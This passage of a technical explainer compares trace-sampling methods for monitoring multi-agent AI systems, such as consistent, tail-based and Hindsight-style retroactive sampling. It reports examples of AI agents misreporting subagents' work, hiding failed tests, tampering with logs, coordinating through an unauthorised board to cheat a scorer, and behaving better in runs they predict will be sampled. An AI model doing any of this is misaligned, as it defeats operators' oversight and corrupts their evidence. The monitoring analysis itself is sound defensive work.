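The software keeps a record if *R* ≥ *T* and drops it otherwise. *T* is the number of the 2<sup>56</sup> possible values of *R* that the software rejects, so *T* is 0 at a sampling rate of 100 percent.

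Suppose the operator samples A's transcripts at 25 percent and B's at 10 percent. Hexadecimal digits run from 0 to 9 and then from a to f, so A's threshold, three quarters of the way up the range, is c0000000000000. B's threshold is nine tenths of the way up and starts with e666. If *R* starts with anything from 0 to b, neither instance's software keeps its transcript. If *R* starts with c or d, only A's does. If it starts with e, A's does, and whether B's does too depends on the next few digits. If it starts with f, both do.

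For one million exchanges, each in its own trace, the operator can expect:

| Transcripts kept | Values of *R* | Consistent sampling | Separate draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | e666… and above | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Only A's | From c000… to just below e666… | 150,000 | 225,000 |
| Only B's | None | 0 | 75,000 |
| Neither | Below c000… | 750,000 | 675,000 |

Both methods store 350,000 transcripts. Consistent sampling captures both sides of four times as many exchanges, but it captures at least one side of only 250,000 exchanges, compared with 325,000 for the other method.

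In general, the operator has both records whenever *R* reaches the higher of the two thresholds. This happens with probability min(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub>), compared with *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> for separate draws, which is an improvement by a factor of 1/max(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub>). That factor is four in this example, but there is no improvement if the operator already keeps all of A's transcripts.

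At equal rates, the result is the same as with head-based sampling, as Ertl points out, but fewer things can go wrong. If B's software ignores A's flag, as in the earlier example, but compares the trace identifier with its threshold, the operator still has both sides of 10,000 exchanges in a million instead of 100. The comparison also works when the flag reaches B as 0 by mistake. If B's software starts a new trace, the comparison helps only if the operator gives both traces the same random value, because otherwise B has a different *R*.

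### Longer chains and late decisions

The website in OpenTelemetry's example is a longer chain of the same kind, with sampling rates of 100 percent for the front end, 10 percent for storage and 0.1 percent for the cache. Out of every million traces, consistent sampling gives the operator 1,000 complete ones, 99,000 with records from only the front end and storage, and 900,000 with only the front end's record. If each service sampled separately, 900 of the 1,000 cache records would have no matching storage record.

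If an operator applied the same rates to a coordinating agent, its coding agents and a search agent, it would have the other agents' logs of a request whenever it had the search agent's. The chance of having every log equals the lowest sampling rate among the agents, however many there are. For five agents sampled at 10 percent, that chance is one in ten, compared with one in 100,000 if each agent were sampled independently.

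B's software can also wait until a span ends to choose its sampling rate. Ertl's method lets the rate depend on almost any information the software has about the span, including its duration and whether it had errors. In the payment example, B's software could raise its rate from 10 to 100 percent once the three tests had crashed, which head-based sampling can't do. The operator would then have B's transcript of every such run. The share of these runs with both transcripts would rise from 10 percent to only 25 percent, because A's software has no information about the crashes and would still sample at 25 percent.

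Ertl calls this method *partial trace sampling* because many of the resulting traces lack some of their spans. *Partial trace sampling*, from Dynatrace, the monitoring company where Ertl works, recommends the method for parts of a system that run rarely. The operator can sample the busy front end at a low rate and the rare branches at a high rate, to avoid losing most of the logs from those branches. Those logs are still useful without the front end's log if the operator only wants to know how often one backend service calls another.

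### What each record carries

The sampled flag shows only that A's software kept its record. To work out how many traces that record represents, an analyst also needs the sampling rate. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* therefore has the software write the threshold under the key `th` in `tracestate`, a header sent alongside `traceparent`. The software leaves off trailing zeros, so a record kept at 25 percent has `th:c` and one kept at 1 percent has `th:fd70a4`. OpenTelemetry's libraries also store this value with the span. From `th:c`, the analyst can work out that the record represents four traces, including its own.

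The monitoring company Elastic wanted this because sampling can make its charts understate traffic. *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* explains that if an operator samples at 10 percent, charts that simply count the traces that arrive show a tenth of the real traffic.

Another key, `rv`, holds an explicit random value for systems whose trace identifiers aren't random. Every component passes it on unchanged. OpenTelemetry gives the example `rv:6e6d1a75832a2f`, which is 43.1 percent of the way up the range, so software keeps the trace at any sampling rate of 56.9 percent or more.

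Every trace has a break-even rate like this from the moment it starts. A reviewer who wants complete groups of logs can therefore sort the stored traces by *R* and begin with the highest, which even the parties with the lowest sampling rates have kept. This order doesn't favour any kind of run as long as *R* is unrelated to what happened in the run.

Operators can apply the rule again to transcripts they have already stored. Suppose the operator above has too many transcripts and applies B's 10 percent threshold to all of them. This removes the 150,000 of A's transcripts that have no partner and leaves only complete pairs. The operator could also halve both rates, to 12.5 and 5 percent, and still have both sides of 5 percent of exchanges. If it instead discarded half of the stored transcripts at random, it would have both sides of only 2.5 percent. A later stage can lower a sampling rate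 but not raise it, because the transcripts dropped earlier no longer exist.

An operator that stores every transcript could use the same rule to choose which ones an LLM judge reads. At a 1 percent sampling rate, the judge would get both sides of 1 percent of exchanges, and the operator could show it the two sides together.

### From the specification to working software

OpenTelemetry's first tracing specification included a sampler based on the trace identifier but did not specify the exact calculation. Libraries in different programming languages could reach different decisions about the same identifier, so OpenTelemetry recommended the sampler only for root spans. This caused little trouble at the time because most open-source tracing systems made sampling decisions only at the root.

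The working group had wanted a consistent method from the start but couldn't agree on which digits of the identifier were random. A common workaround is to pass the identifier through a *hash function*, which always produces the same random-looking number for the same input. The group considered this unsuitable for a specification that has to be implemented in every programming language. The W3C resolved the question in a draft of its next standard, Trace Context Level 2, by adding a flag for identifiers whose last 56 bits are random. In 2025, OpenTelemetry adopted those bits as *R* and announced the threshold rule and the `th` and `rv` keys.

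Adoption was still early in 2026. In August, OpenTelemetry's document on the two keys still had the status "Development". Elastic has written Java, JavaScript and Python samplers that follow the specification. The Java version is in an "incubator" package, and the Python version is in a module with "experimental" in its name. OpenTelemetry also labels the JavaScript package experimental and warns that new releases may break existing code. In its own distributions of the libraries, Elastic turns the samplers on by default with a sampling rate of 100 percent.

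In the setup that Elastic recommends, B's software copies A's threshold. The operator gets a recorded rate, but A and B can't have different rates. To sample A at 25 percent and B at 10 percent, the operator would have to configure B's software to use its own threshold instead of A's. OpenTelemetry allows this but warns that it can produce incomplete traces.

Mixing old and new libraries is riskier because two programs that calculate differently from the same identifier may make the same choice no more often than if they sampled independently. OpenTelemetry advises operators to keep limiting the sampler to root spans until they have upgraded every library. They can confirm the upgrade is complete by checking that every span has the new random flag. OpenTelemetry also updated a sampler in its Collector, a program that receives records and forwards them to storage. The sampler still hashes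 identifiers as before, but it now writes the result as an `rv` value so that later stages can follow the same decision.

### Network packets and business surveys

Duffield and Grossglauser (2001) proposed the same idea in *Trajectory Sampling for Direct Traffic Observation* to track data packets through an internet provider's network. If every router picked packets at random, the provider would rarely see the same packet at two routers and couldn't reconstruct its path. They proposed that every router instead apply the same hash function to each packet's content and report the packet if the result falls in a chosen range. The routers then report a packet at every link it crosses or at none.

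This needs no trace identifier, because the packet itself supplies the random value. But the routers have to hash only the parts of the packet that stay the same along the way, which excludes the counter that each router lowers by one. Those parts must also differ between packets. In a recording of one million packets, Duffield and Grossglauser found that too many had identical 20-byte headers. Hashing 40 bytes, which included some of the message, made duplicates rare, and most of the remaining ones were exact copies of routine acknowledgements. They also found that addresses in the sample closely matched those in the full recording when they hashed 40 bytes, but not when they hashed the header alone.

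An operator of AI agents could hash the text of each message in the same way, since both transcripts contain it. The same two conditions would apply. If Claude Code inserts a backslash into B's report before A reads it, the copies no longer match, and the operator may keep one and drop the other. A stock reply such as "All tests pass" always has the same hash, so the operator would keep every instance of it or none.

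Packet sampling also shows that a shared decision does not guarantee a usable pair. To save bandwidth, the routers send a short label of about 20 bits in place of the packet. In one of Duffield and Grossglauser's examples, even the best label length meant discarding about 7 percent of samples because their labels were not unique. Trace identifiers have 128 bits, so accidental matches are not a practical concern, but lost reports are. *Trajectory Sampling with Unreliable Reporting* (Duffield and Grossglauser, 2004) extended the method to deal with lost reports. If each transcript has an independent 5 percent chance of getting lost on the way to storage, the operator loses one or both sides of nearly 10 percent of the pairs it meant to keep.

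Statisticians had been using shared random values for longer, under the names *coordinated sampling* and *permanent random numbers*. *Get the Most out of Your Sample* (2011) reports that survey researchers had used permanent random numbers for almost four decades. For example, a statistics office might give every company a random number once, then each year survey the companies whose numbers fall below a threshold. Most of the companies are the same from year to year, so a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change in the economy than a change in who answered. According to *Hot PATE* (2023), statisticians introduced the technique to keep samples stable. *Estimation for Monotone Sampling* (2012) says that people in statistics and computer science have rediscovered it many times for different purposes.

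One of these purposes is to estimate how much two large sets have in common. *High Speed Hashing for Integers and Strings* (2015) explains how to do this with a hash function and a threshold. Suppose A and B have each opened tens of thousands of files, 5,000 of which are the same, and the operator keeps each file name whose hash falls in the chosen 1 percent of the range. About 50 shared names will appear in both samples, and multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of about 5,000. If the operator drew a separate 1 percent sample from each set, an average of only 0.5 shared names would appear in both.

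### Estimating totals from the pairs that remain

Some questions need both transcripts, such as how often A misreports what B did. As in the earlier network estimates, the operator weights each sampled pair by one over the joint inclusion probability, which is the chance that both transcripts are sampled. D. G. Horvitz and D. J. Thompson published a general version of this method in 1952, in a paper cited by *What you can do with Coordinated Samples* (2012). With consistent sampling, the joint inclusion probability is the lower of the two sampling rates, so at rates of 25 and 10 percent each pair counts as 10. An analyst who wrongly assumed the two sides were sampled independently would count each pair as 40 and overestimate the total fourfold.

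Suppose that A misreports B's work in 1,000 exchanges, each in its own trace, and that the operator samples both agents at 1 percent. If *π* is the joint inclusion probability, each of the *N* exchanges adds 1/*π* to the estimate with probability *π* and otherwise adds nothing. The variance for one exchange is therefore 1/*π* − 1, and the standard error of the total is

√(*N*(1/*π* − 1)).

With consistent sampling, *π* is 0.01 and the standard error is √(1,000 × 99), or about 315. With separate draws, *π* is 0.0001 and the standard error is √(1,000 × 9,999), or about 3,160.

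An error of about 3,160 on a true total of 1,000 makes the estimate useless. With separate draws, the operator finds no pairs about 90 percent of the time and concludes that A never misreports anything. Most of the rest of the time, it finds one pair and estimates 10,000. With consistent sampling, it finds between 4 and 16 pairs about 96 percent of the time, so its estimate falls between 400 and 1,600, which is rough but enough to distinguish 1,000 cases from 10,000.

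The errors are larger when exchanges share traces, because the operator keeps or drops them together. If the same 1,000 exchanges came from 50 traces with 20 exchanges each, the standard error with consistent sampling would be √(50 × 20² × 99), or about 1,410. Estimates from a few very long runs are therefore much less precise than estimates from the same number of exchanges spread across many short runs.

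Consistent sampling is slightly worse for questions that one record can answer, such as how many exchanges took place, because it covers fewer exchanges. The standard error for 1,000 exchanges would be about 222 with separate draws and 315 with consistent sampling. *Get the Most out of Your Sample* makes the more general point that coordination can greatly improve estimates that compare several sets of data, but increases the variance of simple sums because the records tend to be included or left out together.

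### Using traces with missing records

When A and B have different rates, the operator ends up with many traces that contain only A's transcript. Ertl developed an estimator that makes use of them. Take a trace with one transcript from A and one from B, at 25 and 10 percent, and suppose the operator wants to estimate the total number of transcripts. If it uses only complete traces, it has to count each one as 20 transcripts, or two times 10. With Ertl's method, it counts each of A's transcripts as four and each of B's as 10, wherever they appear. The average is still correct, because

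0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × (4 + 10) = 2.

The true total for 1,000 such traces is 2,000 transcripts. The standard error is about 190 if the operator uses only complete traces and about 134 with Ertl's method. Ertl's method also doesn't require knowing which traces are complete, which can be hard to tell if the missing span is at the end of a branch.

The extra records don't help with a question that needs both sides, because the operator can't tell from A's transcript alone whether A misreported B's work. Questions about things that did not happen are even harder to answer. Suppose A posts an item on a task list, B reads it as part of the same trace, and the operator wants to count the items that nobody read. In 15 percent of cases the operator has only A's transcript, so the item looks unread and Ertl's formula would add four to the count. In the 10 percent of cases where the operator has both transcripts,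 the formula would subtract six. These errors cancel out on average, but a small sample could produce a negative count.

Ertl also suggests limiting the rates to 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so that every record counts as a whole number of traces. OpenTelemetry instead lets operators choose almost any rate and rounds the threshold, by default to about four significant digits. At 10 percent, each record counts as 9.9994 traces, an error too small to matter.

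### Random identifiers and secret keys

These calculations assume that *R* is equally likely to take any value. If a program numbered its traces 1, 2, 3 and so on, *R* would be close to 0 for every trace, and the software would drop them all at any ordinary sampling rate below 100 percent. If the leading digits of *R* came from a machine number, the operator would keep every trace from some machines and none from others. This is why the W3C's draft has a flag for random identifiers and why OpenTelemetry provides `rv` for systems that can't produce them.

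The sampling rate must also not depend on *R*. If A's software samples 25 percent of traces, and B's software keeps its record whenever A's did but logs its own rate as 100 percent, each of B's records will be counted as one trace when it represents four. Any total based on those records will then be too low by a factor of four. OpenTelemetry requires a sampler to delete the threshold from its output if it doesn't know the true probability, because a wrong rate is more misleading than a missing one.

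The sample can mislead the operator if agents can predict which runs the operator will keep. The trace identifier travels with the request, so anyone who knows it and the sampling rate can work out in advance whether the operator will keep the run. If an agent behaved better in the runs it expected the operator to keep, those runs would not represent the others. Multiplying by 100 would then extrapolate that better behaviour to every run, and nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake. A predictable sample is therefore weaker evidence that the agents are not coordinating, even if it contains both sides of every exchange.

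*Techniques for IP Packet Selection* (Zseby et al., 2009), an internet standard for sampling packets, discusses the same weakness in hash-based sampling and recommends a cryptographic hash with a secret input where possible. An operator of AI agents could compute *R* from the trace identifier and a secret key. If the logging software for A and B used the same key, the two would still agree, and the nesting and weights would not change. Cryptographic hashes took about seven to ten times as long as simpler ones, a serious obstacle for routers that had to check every packet. An operator that samples whole transcripts needs only one hash for each, so the added time would be negligible.

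Using a key adds some work. The operator has to keep the key and the resulting *R* where the agents can't read them, which rules out sending *R* with the request as an `rv` value. It also has to change the key for all parties at the same time, or A's and B's software will compute different values of *R* during the changeover. An operator that only wants to measure how often requests fail can probably do without a key, but one looking for forbidden coordination should use one.

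## Tail-based and retroactive sampling, which decide after the event

Head-based sampling and most consistent sampling choose traces before anyone knows what the agents will do in them. In *tail-based sampling*, the operator collects all the spans of a trace before deciding whether to keep the trace. In *retroactive sampling*, each machine holds its own records for a while and sends them to storage only if a warning sign appears.

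### Collecting everything first

The OpenTelemetry Collector includes a tail sampler, and pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) documents its settings. In the payment example, it would work like this:

1. A's and B's software record every span and send it to the collector, whatever happens in the run.
2. The collector groups the spans by trace identifier.
3. It waits, by default for 30 seconds after a trace's first span arrives.
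4. It checks the trace against the operator's rules.
5. If a rule selects the trace, the collector forwards all of its spans to storage, both A's and B's. Otherwise it deletes them all.

A rule can select traces that contain an error, took longer than a set limit, or have a certain attribute on any span. The attribute can be a number, so an operator could have a small model score how suspicious each of B's replies is and keep every trace with a reply that scores above 0.8. Another kind of rule keeps a random percentage of traces, and a "drop" rule overrides all the others.

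A warning sign in either party's spans is enough to keep both parties' records. If B's software marks the crashed tests as an error, an error rule also keeps A's instruction and A's assurance to the user, even though nothing in A's own spans looked wrong.

The operator in the earlier example has 50,000 runs a day, 50 of which include a subagent that hides failed tests. A 1 percent head-based sample stores 500 runs a day and includes, on average, one of these 50 every two days. If a rule applied after each run instead selects 80 percent of the runs with the problem and 1 percent of the others, the operator stores about 540 runs a day, 40 of which have the problem.

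Random samples also contain many near-identical traces and few of the rare paths through a system. *Gleaner* (2026) counts the different paths, or sequences of operations, that requests follow in Train-Ticket, a test system modelled on a ticket-booking service. The most common 24.3 percent of these paths account for 82.3 percent of the traces.

A sample chosen by content no longer represents all runs. If the operator keeps every trace with an error and 1 percent of the rest, an analyst has to count each error trace once and each of the others 100 times to correct for this. The tail sampler can make this possible by recording the name of the deciding rule on each span, but the operator has to turn that feature on.

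### One collector for each trace

A busy system needs several collectors, and all the spans of a trace must reach the same one. Suppose A's spans go to one collector and B's to another, and only B's spans include a crash. The second collector keeps B's spans, but the first receives nothing unusual and deletes A's. The operator is left with only B's side of the interaction, even though both sides were collected.

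The usual remedy is two layers of collectors. The first layer only forwards each span to a second-layer collector chosen by trace identifier, so A's and B's spans reach the same collector.

This works only if A and B have the same trace identifier, and some agent systems don't pass it along. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log. To follow a request, an engineer has to join the logs of the agents it reached. Passing the trace context through A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, would let the engineer follow the request directly. Until then, a tail sampler would treat each agent's spans as a separate trace and could keep the trace with the error but drop the others.

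### Spans that arrive after the decision

A web request usually finishes well within 30 seconds, so few of its spans arrive late. An agent's run may last hours, with spans arriving throughout. The collector would decide after A's first few model calls, before B had run any tests.

How the collector handles later spans depends on how busy it is. By default, it keeps entries for 50,000 traces, and each new trace replaces the oldest. While a trace has an entry, its late spans get the same decision as its early ones. At 50,000 runs a day, an entry lasts about a day, so if A's run looked normal in its first 30 seconds, the collector deletes everything that follows, including B's crash.

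At 1,000 new traces a second, an entry lasts 50 seconds. After that, the collector treats the next span as the start of a new trace, waits another 30 seconds and makes a new decision. This would cut an hour-long run into short pieces, and the collector might keep the piece with B's crash but not the earlier piece with A's instruction. Above about 1,670 new traces a second, the collector starts to lose entries before it makes the first decision.

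An operator can give the collector a cache that stores its decisions for longer. The collector then keeps all later spans of a trace it has already decided to keep, but it can't restore earlier spans because the cache holds only identifiers.

For agents, a wait of a day or more would make more sense, with the collector deciding sooner if the root span arrives. A's root span normally ends last, so the run is probably over when it arrives, though a subagent in the background could still be working. A newer setting checks each batch of spans on arrival and keeps the trace as soon as a rule selects it. With a long wait, B's crash after 20 minutes would then also save A's instruction, because the collector would still be holding it.

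Long waits need a lot of memory. Elastic contributed the newer setting and a way to hold waiting spans on disk, which together cut memory use by up to 65 percent but use more processing power. The disk option is still under development and off by default. Operators should also check the optional limit on trace size, because the collector immediately drops any trace above it to protect its memory, and the longest agent runs are the most likely to exceed it.

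### What it costs

Zhang and colleagues point out that tail-based sampling needs about 100 times the collector capacity of 1 percent head-based sampling, even if capacity scales perfectly. This is because the collectors have to receive every trace instead of one in 100. The operator saves only on final storage. If the collectors are in another region or with another cloud provider, the operator also pays to send all the data there, as VictoriaMetrics (2026) notes, and then deletes 90 percent or more of it within minutes.

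OpenTelemetry says that tail-based sampling can take dozens or even hundreds of machines. Commercial services limit how much data they accept for it. Zhang and colleagues found limits such as 34 spans a second per machine, above which the service switched to head-based sampling or dropped individual spans.

Some operators therefore combine head-based and tail-based sampling, as *Mint* (2024) reports Alibaba did. If a head-based sampler first keeps 10 percent of traces and a tail-based sampler then keeps every error among them, the collectors handle a tenth of the data, but the operator also keeps only a tenth of the errors.

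An operator of AI agents may find it quite manageable to send every run to the collectors. If each of the 50,000 daily runs produces one 1.6-megabyte transcript, like the 200-call run in the first section, the collectors receive 80 gigabytes a day, or just under one megabyte a second. If the software instead records the full input of every model call, the total rises to 8 terabytes a day, or about 93 megabytes a second, so storing each message once matters more here than the choice of sampling method.

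### Hindsight leaves the records where they are

Hindsight, the tracing system that Zhang and colleagues built, rests on the observation that writing trace data to a machine's own memory is cheap, while sending it elsewhere and processing it is expensive. A small program on each machine manages the local data. The paper calls this program an agent, so the word *recorder* is clearer here. The system works in seven steps:

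1. When a request arrives, Hindsight gives it a trace identifier, which travels with the request as usual.
2. Every component writes its spans to local memory and sends nothing.
3. When the request moves to another machine, it carries the address of the previous recorder. The new machine stores this address, called a *breadcrumb*. The sender can store the receiver's address as well.
4. If a component detects a symptom, such as an error or a long delay, it fires a *trigger* with the trace identifier.
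5. A central coordinator gets the breadcrumbs from that machine's recorder, contacts the recorders they point to, gets their breadcrumbs, and continues until it has reached every machine that handled the request.
6. Each recorder sets aside its part of the trace and sends it to storage.
7. If no trigger fires, the recorder eventually overwrites the data, starting with the trace that has been inactive longest.

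The time between writing a record and overwriting it is called the *event horizon*. Hindsight's default one-gigabyte buffer gives a horizon of about a minute.

In the payment example, the crash would fire a trigger on B's machine. The coordinator would follow B's breadcrumb to A's machine, and the operator would get both records. The trigger also travels onward with the request, so any instance B started afterwards would receive it without waiting for the coordinator.

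Hindsight has built-in triggers for errors, unusually high values and rare categories. An operator of agents could use the rare-category trigger to flag runs that call a tool almost no other run uses. Developers can also write their own triggers, since a trigger is just code that calls Hindsight with a trace identifier.

When triggers select more data than the network can carry, the recorders have to discard some of it. Hindsight uses the idea behind consistent sampling: every recorder computes a trace's priority from the trace's identifier, so they all tend to discard the same traces. If each recorder instead discarded whatever came last in its queue, many traces would lose one part.

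### How well it worked

Zhang and colleagues compared Hindsight with the other methods on a benchmark of 93 services, whose structure they derived from Alibaba's production traces. They ran it on 14 machines with 544 processor cores and raised the load to 14,000 requests a second. The benchmark picked 1 percent of requests at random as "edge cases", the rare requests a developer would want to see, and marked each one when it finished. The tail sampler looked for the mark, and Hindsight fired a trigger.

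| Method | Peak load, compared with no tracing | Edge cases with complete traces | Highest network traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head-based at 1% | About the same | About 1% | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail-based, sending in the background | 14% lower | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s |
| Tail-based, with the application waiting for each send | 42% lower | At most 47 a second, at 6,000 requests a second (about 78%) | 72.2 MB/s |
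| Hindsight | Less than 3.5% lower | 99 to 100% | 2.6 MB/s |

At the highest load, ordinary tail-based sampling recorded 1.44 complete edge cases a second, fewer than the 1.64 for head-based sampling. The applications had begun dropping spans regardless of which trace they belonged to, and 98.8 percent of the traces that the collector captured had gaps. An overloaded tail sampler thus produces the same broken pairs as independent sampling.

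The researchers also simulated a faulty trigger by setting one to fire on half of all requests, alongside two others that fired on 0.1 and 1 percent. They limited each recorder to sending one megabyte a second. Hindsight still captured nearly all the traces from the two rarer triggers, because it gives each trigger a share of the capacity. Following the breadcrumbs took less than 13 milliseconds at normal load and up to 86 milliseconds when the faulty trigger fired thousands of times a second.

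A late trigger was much more harmful. With a 10-megabyte buffer, a delay of 500 milliseconds cut the share of complete traces to 58 percent, and 600 milliseconds cut it to under 20 percent. With a 100-megabyte buffer, the share stayed above 90 percent for delays of up to three seconds but fell below 20 percent by 6.4 seconds.

These results are strong evidence that Hindsight can collect a trace once something has flagged it. In the main experiment, though, the benchmark labelled the edge cases, so the trigger could not miss one. In other tests, Hindsight had to detect injected errors and delays, which are easy for a program to recognise. None of the experiments involved a problem that is hard to detect, as coordination between agents often will be.

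VictoriaMetrics, which sells monitoring software, presented a different version in 2026. Each machine holds its spans in a queue on disk and sends the collector only 33 bytes per span: the trace identifier, the start and end times and a status code. The collector chooses which traces to keep and sends their identifiers back to all machines, so the system needs no breadcrumbs. In the company's benchmark, with 15,000 to 30,000 spans a second, this cut network traffic by about 70 percent and processor and memory use by 60 to 70 percent compared with tail-based sampling. The system is a prototype, and its advantage shrinks if the rules need more than 33 bytes per span. A rule that has an LLM judge read a reply would need far more, unless the judge runs on B's machine and sends only its score.

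### Lateral traces

The cause of a problem is sometimes in another request, as in the earlier example of the slow queue. Zhang and colleagues call the traces of these related requests *lateral traces*. A Hindsight trigger can include a list of other trace identifiers, and the recorders then collect the whole group.

The researchers tested this on the Hadoop Distributed File System, which spreads files over many machines. All requests pass through a queue at one central server. Hindsight tracked the ten requests that had most recently left the queue, and a trigger fired when a request's waiting time exceeded the 99.99th percentile. The researchers kept the system busy with small read requests, then added ten slow requests to create files.

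The trigger fired on a read request that had been delayed by the first slow request, and the ten lateral traces included that slow request. Hindsight captured all ten slow requests, eight unrelated requests from before the first of them, and nine more reads.

This is similar to finding the other party to an exchange. Suppose agents A and B work for different users and share a task list. A posts a suggestion, B reads it an hour later, and B's next action sets off a trigger. A's trace has a different identifier, and B's breadcrumbs don't lead to it because B never received a call from A. If the trigger includes the traces of agents that recently wrote to the list, the operator can still get A's record.

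Tail-based sampling can't easily do this because collectors receive traces according to their identifiers. A's and B's traces probably go to different collectors, and a decision about one can't affect the other. Head-based sampling has a similar problem. OpenTelemetry's *Links-based sampling* notes that the usual sampler decides on each trace separately, even when a developer has joined them with a span link. It describes sampling all linked traces together as desirable and gives an example sampler that makes complete sets more likely.

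The method from the file-system test would need to change for agents. In a queue, requests leave in order and the effect is immediate, so the last ten requests are a good guess at the cause of a delay. On a task list with 200 posts an hour, the last ten posts cover only three minutes, so they would miss A's suggestion from an hour earlier. It would be better for the software to record which item B read and who wrote it, which requires an identifier for the exchange.

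The group can also become very large. If 1,000 agents read the item that B read, all their transcripts are possible lateral traces. Storing them at 1.6 megabytes each takes only 1.6 gigabytes, but someone has to read them. Wijk and two colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating an incident with about 1,000 agents. But a group limited to B's direct contacts may be too small. If A gave a plan to a third agent, C, and C passed it to B, the operator would get C's record but not A's, unless the trigger extended to C's contacts.

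### When the warning comes hours later

Hindsight targets only problems whose symptoms appear soon after their causes, and its designers expected triggers to fire within seconds at most. Problems with agents often take longer to appear. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory record at step 3 and fails at step 18. In the payment example, the user may not learn about the skipped tests until the service has been live for a week.

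Coordination can last even longer than a single run. In the incident that Wijk and colleagues investigated, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they did so from July 7 to July 13. The agents developed a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days working together to make the scorer accept it. An operator trying to recover the first posts on July 13 would have needed an event horizon of about six days, whereas Hindsight's default is one minute.

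The one-minute figure comes from the data rates of web services, not from the method. The event horizon is roughly the buffer size divided by the rate at which new data arrives. A gigabyte buffer that lasts a minute fills at about 17 megabytes a second. If the 200-call agent run from earlier takes an hour, it produces 1.6 megabytes, so the same buffer would hold 26 days of such work by one agent. Storing the full input of every call would cut that to about six hours.

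How much a longer horizon helps depends on how late the warnings come. Suppose that delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six hours, which is only an assumption. With an event horizon *H* and a mean delay *m*, the chance that a record still exists when the warning comes is

1 − e<sup>−*H*/*m*</sup>.

This is 0.3 percent for a horizon of one minute, 63 percent for six hours, and 98 percent for a day.

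The horizon for a pair is the shorter of the two parties' horizons, because the trace is incomplete once either recorder overwrites its part. The record of the party that finishes first is at greater risk of being overwritten. If B works for ten minutes on Monday and A continues until Thursday, B's record is about three days old by the time A finishes, and B's machine may also be running many other short jobs that fill the buffer quickly. The horizon therefore needs to cover A's whole run plus the expected delay of a warning.

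Local buffers have two other problems when the machine belongs to an agent. Operators often run agents in temporary sandboxes, and a buffer inside the sandbox disappears with it. An agent with command-line access might also change or delete the buffer. According to Greenblatt, the agents' attempts to deceive the scorer included attempts to tamper with logs. The buffer should be outside the sandbox, where the agent can't write to it.

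tianpan.co's *The OpenTelemetry Tail Sampler That Dropped Exactly the LLM Spans* (2026), a post on a personal blog, proposes a similar approach for chatbots. The collector gives every span in a conversation the same session identifier and holds the whole session for some days. If the user complains or contacts support in that time, the operator keeps all of it permanently. This suits problems that a user will notice, and it would also keep an agent's two o'clock exchange when the complaint concerns the one at three. But if two agents coordinate without any harm to their users, nobody may complain.

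An operator who stores every transcript for a month, and fetches A's transcript after a judge flags B's, is doing retroactive sampling with an event horizon of a month. At 80 gigabytes a day, that takes 2.4 terabytes of storage. For many operators this will be simpler than running triggers and breadcrumbs on every machine, but it means holding personal data for longer, and avoiding that was one reason to limit logging.

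### When each side looks ordinary

Every rule or trigger needs something to detect, and many failures of AI agents produce no technical error. Web service operators treat the status code 200 ("OK") as a sign of health. *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that this code is not evidence of a correct answer. B's false report that all payment tests pass would arrive with the status "OK". An error rule would keep the trace only if the software had marked the crashes themselves as errors.

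Some coordination leaves no sign in either party's record alone. For example, two purchasing agents at different companies might each wait for the other to post a price and then post the same one. A reviewer with one transcript would see an agent check a competitor's price and match it, which is normal business. The pattern becomes suspicious only when both transcripts show the same waiting. A trigger on one agent's machine can check only the data there, so probably neither agent's trigger would fire.

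If a trigger fires independently on each party's transcript with probability *s*, the operator keeps the pair with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)². For *s* = 5 percent, this is 9.8 percent. For *s* = 0.1 percent, it is 0.2 percent, a fifth of what a 1 percent head-based sample would keep if both parties were in one trace. Triggers keep more pairs than that sample only if a single transcript reveals coordination more than about 0.5 percent of the time.

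A tail-based collector has an advantage here because it holds both parties' spans before it decides whether to keep them. It could in principle compare them, for example by checking A's assurance to the user against the number of tests B skipped. Zhang and colleagues note that existing tail samplers mainly filter by spans' attributes and measurements, so an operator would have to write the comparison. The comparison would work only within one trace, which excludes the two purchasing agents.

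VictoriaMetrics distinguishes between conditions that one machine can check alone and conditions that the central collector must check because they need data from several machines. Coordination that looks ordinary from each side can only be detected at the collector. An operator could have each machine send the collector a short summary of every run, such as which shared files it opened and when. The collector would look for unrelated runs that match unusually well, and the machines would then send the full transcripts of only those runs. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI agents, and it would find only the patterns that the summaries cover.

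Sampling within traces carries a related risk. *Mint* and *Trace Sampling 2.0* both criticise the usual practice of keeping either all of a trace or none of it, and *Trace Sampling 2.0* proposes choosing individual spans instead. This could save a lot of storage when a developer is looking for a slow database. But a sampler that discards routine-looking spans may lose the ordinary-looking side of an exchange and keep only the other.

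A random sample is the usual protection against problems that no rule anticipates. Hindsight can collect one by immediately firing a trigger for a random share of requests, and an operator can run this alongside the other triggers. Sampling 1 percent of requests this way would keep 1 percent of the unsuspicious pairs whose parties share a trace. The random trigger would also have to collect lateral traces to include pairs like the purchasing agents.

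### The four methods compared

The table assumes that the operator wants both sides of an exchange between two agents.

| Method | What the operator pays for | When it keeps both sides | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head-based | Recording and storing only the sampled share | B's software receives A's flag and follows it | Most rare problems, and exchanges between separate requests |
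| Consistent | The same, plus a small calculation for each record | Both parties use the same random value, and it passes the stricter threshold | Most rare problems. If B's software raises its rate after an error, A's side is often missing |
| Tail-based | Recording, sending and holding everything, but storing only a selection | Both parties share a trace identifier, their spans reach the same collector, and a rule selects the trace | Problems that no rule detects or that appear after the wait, and exchanges between separate requests |
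| Retroactive | Recording everything locally, but sending and storing only a selection | A trigger fires, breadcrumbs or a list of lateral traces lead to the other party, and neither side has overwritten its data | Problems that no trigger detects or that appear after the event horizon |

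## Choosing the shared identifier when the parties are AI instances

The methods so far all depend on a value that A's and B's software share, nearly always the trace identifier. A shared value that software uses to compute whether to keep a record is called a *sampling key*. A trace identifier works well as a key if A started B, but it doesn't connect agents that belong to separate tasks and interact only through a shared file.

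### An orchestrator that passes on its trace

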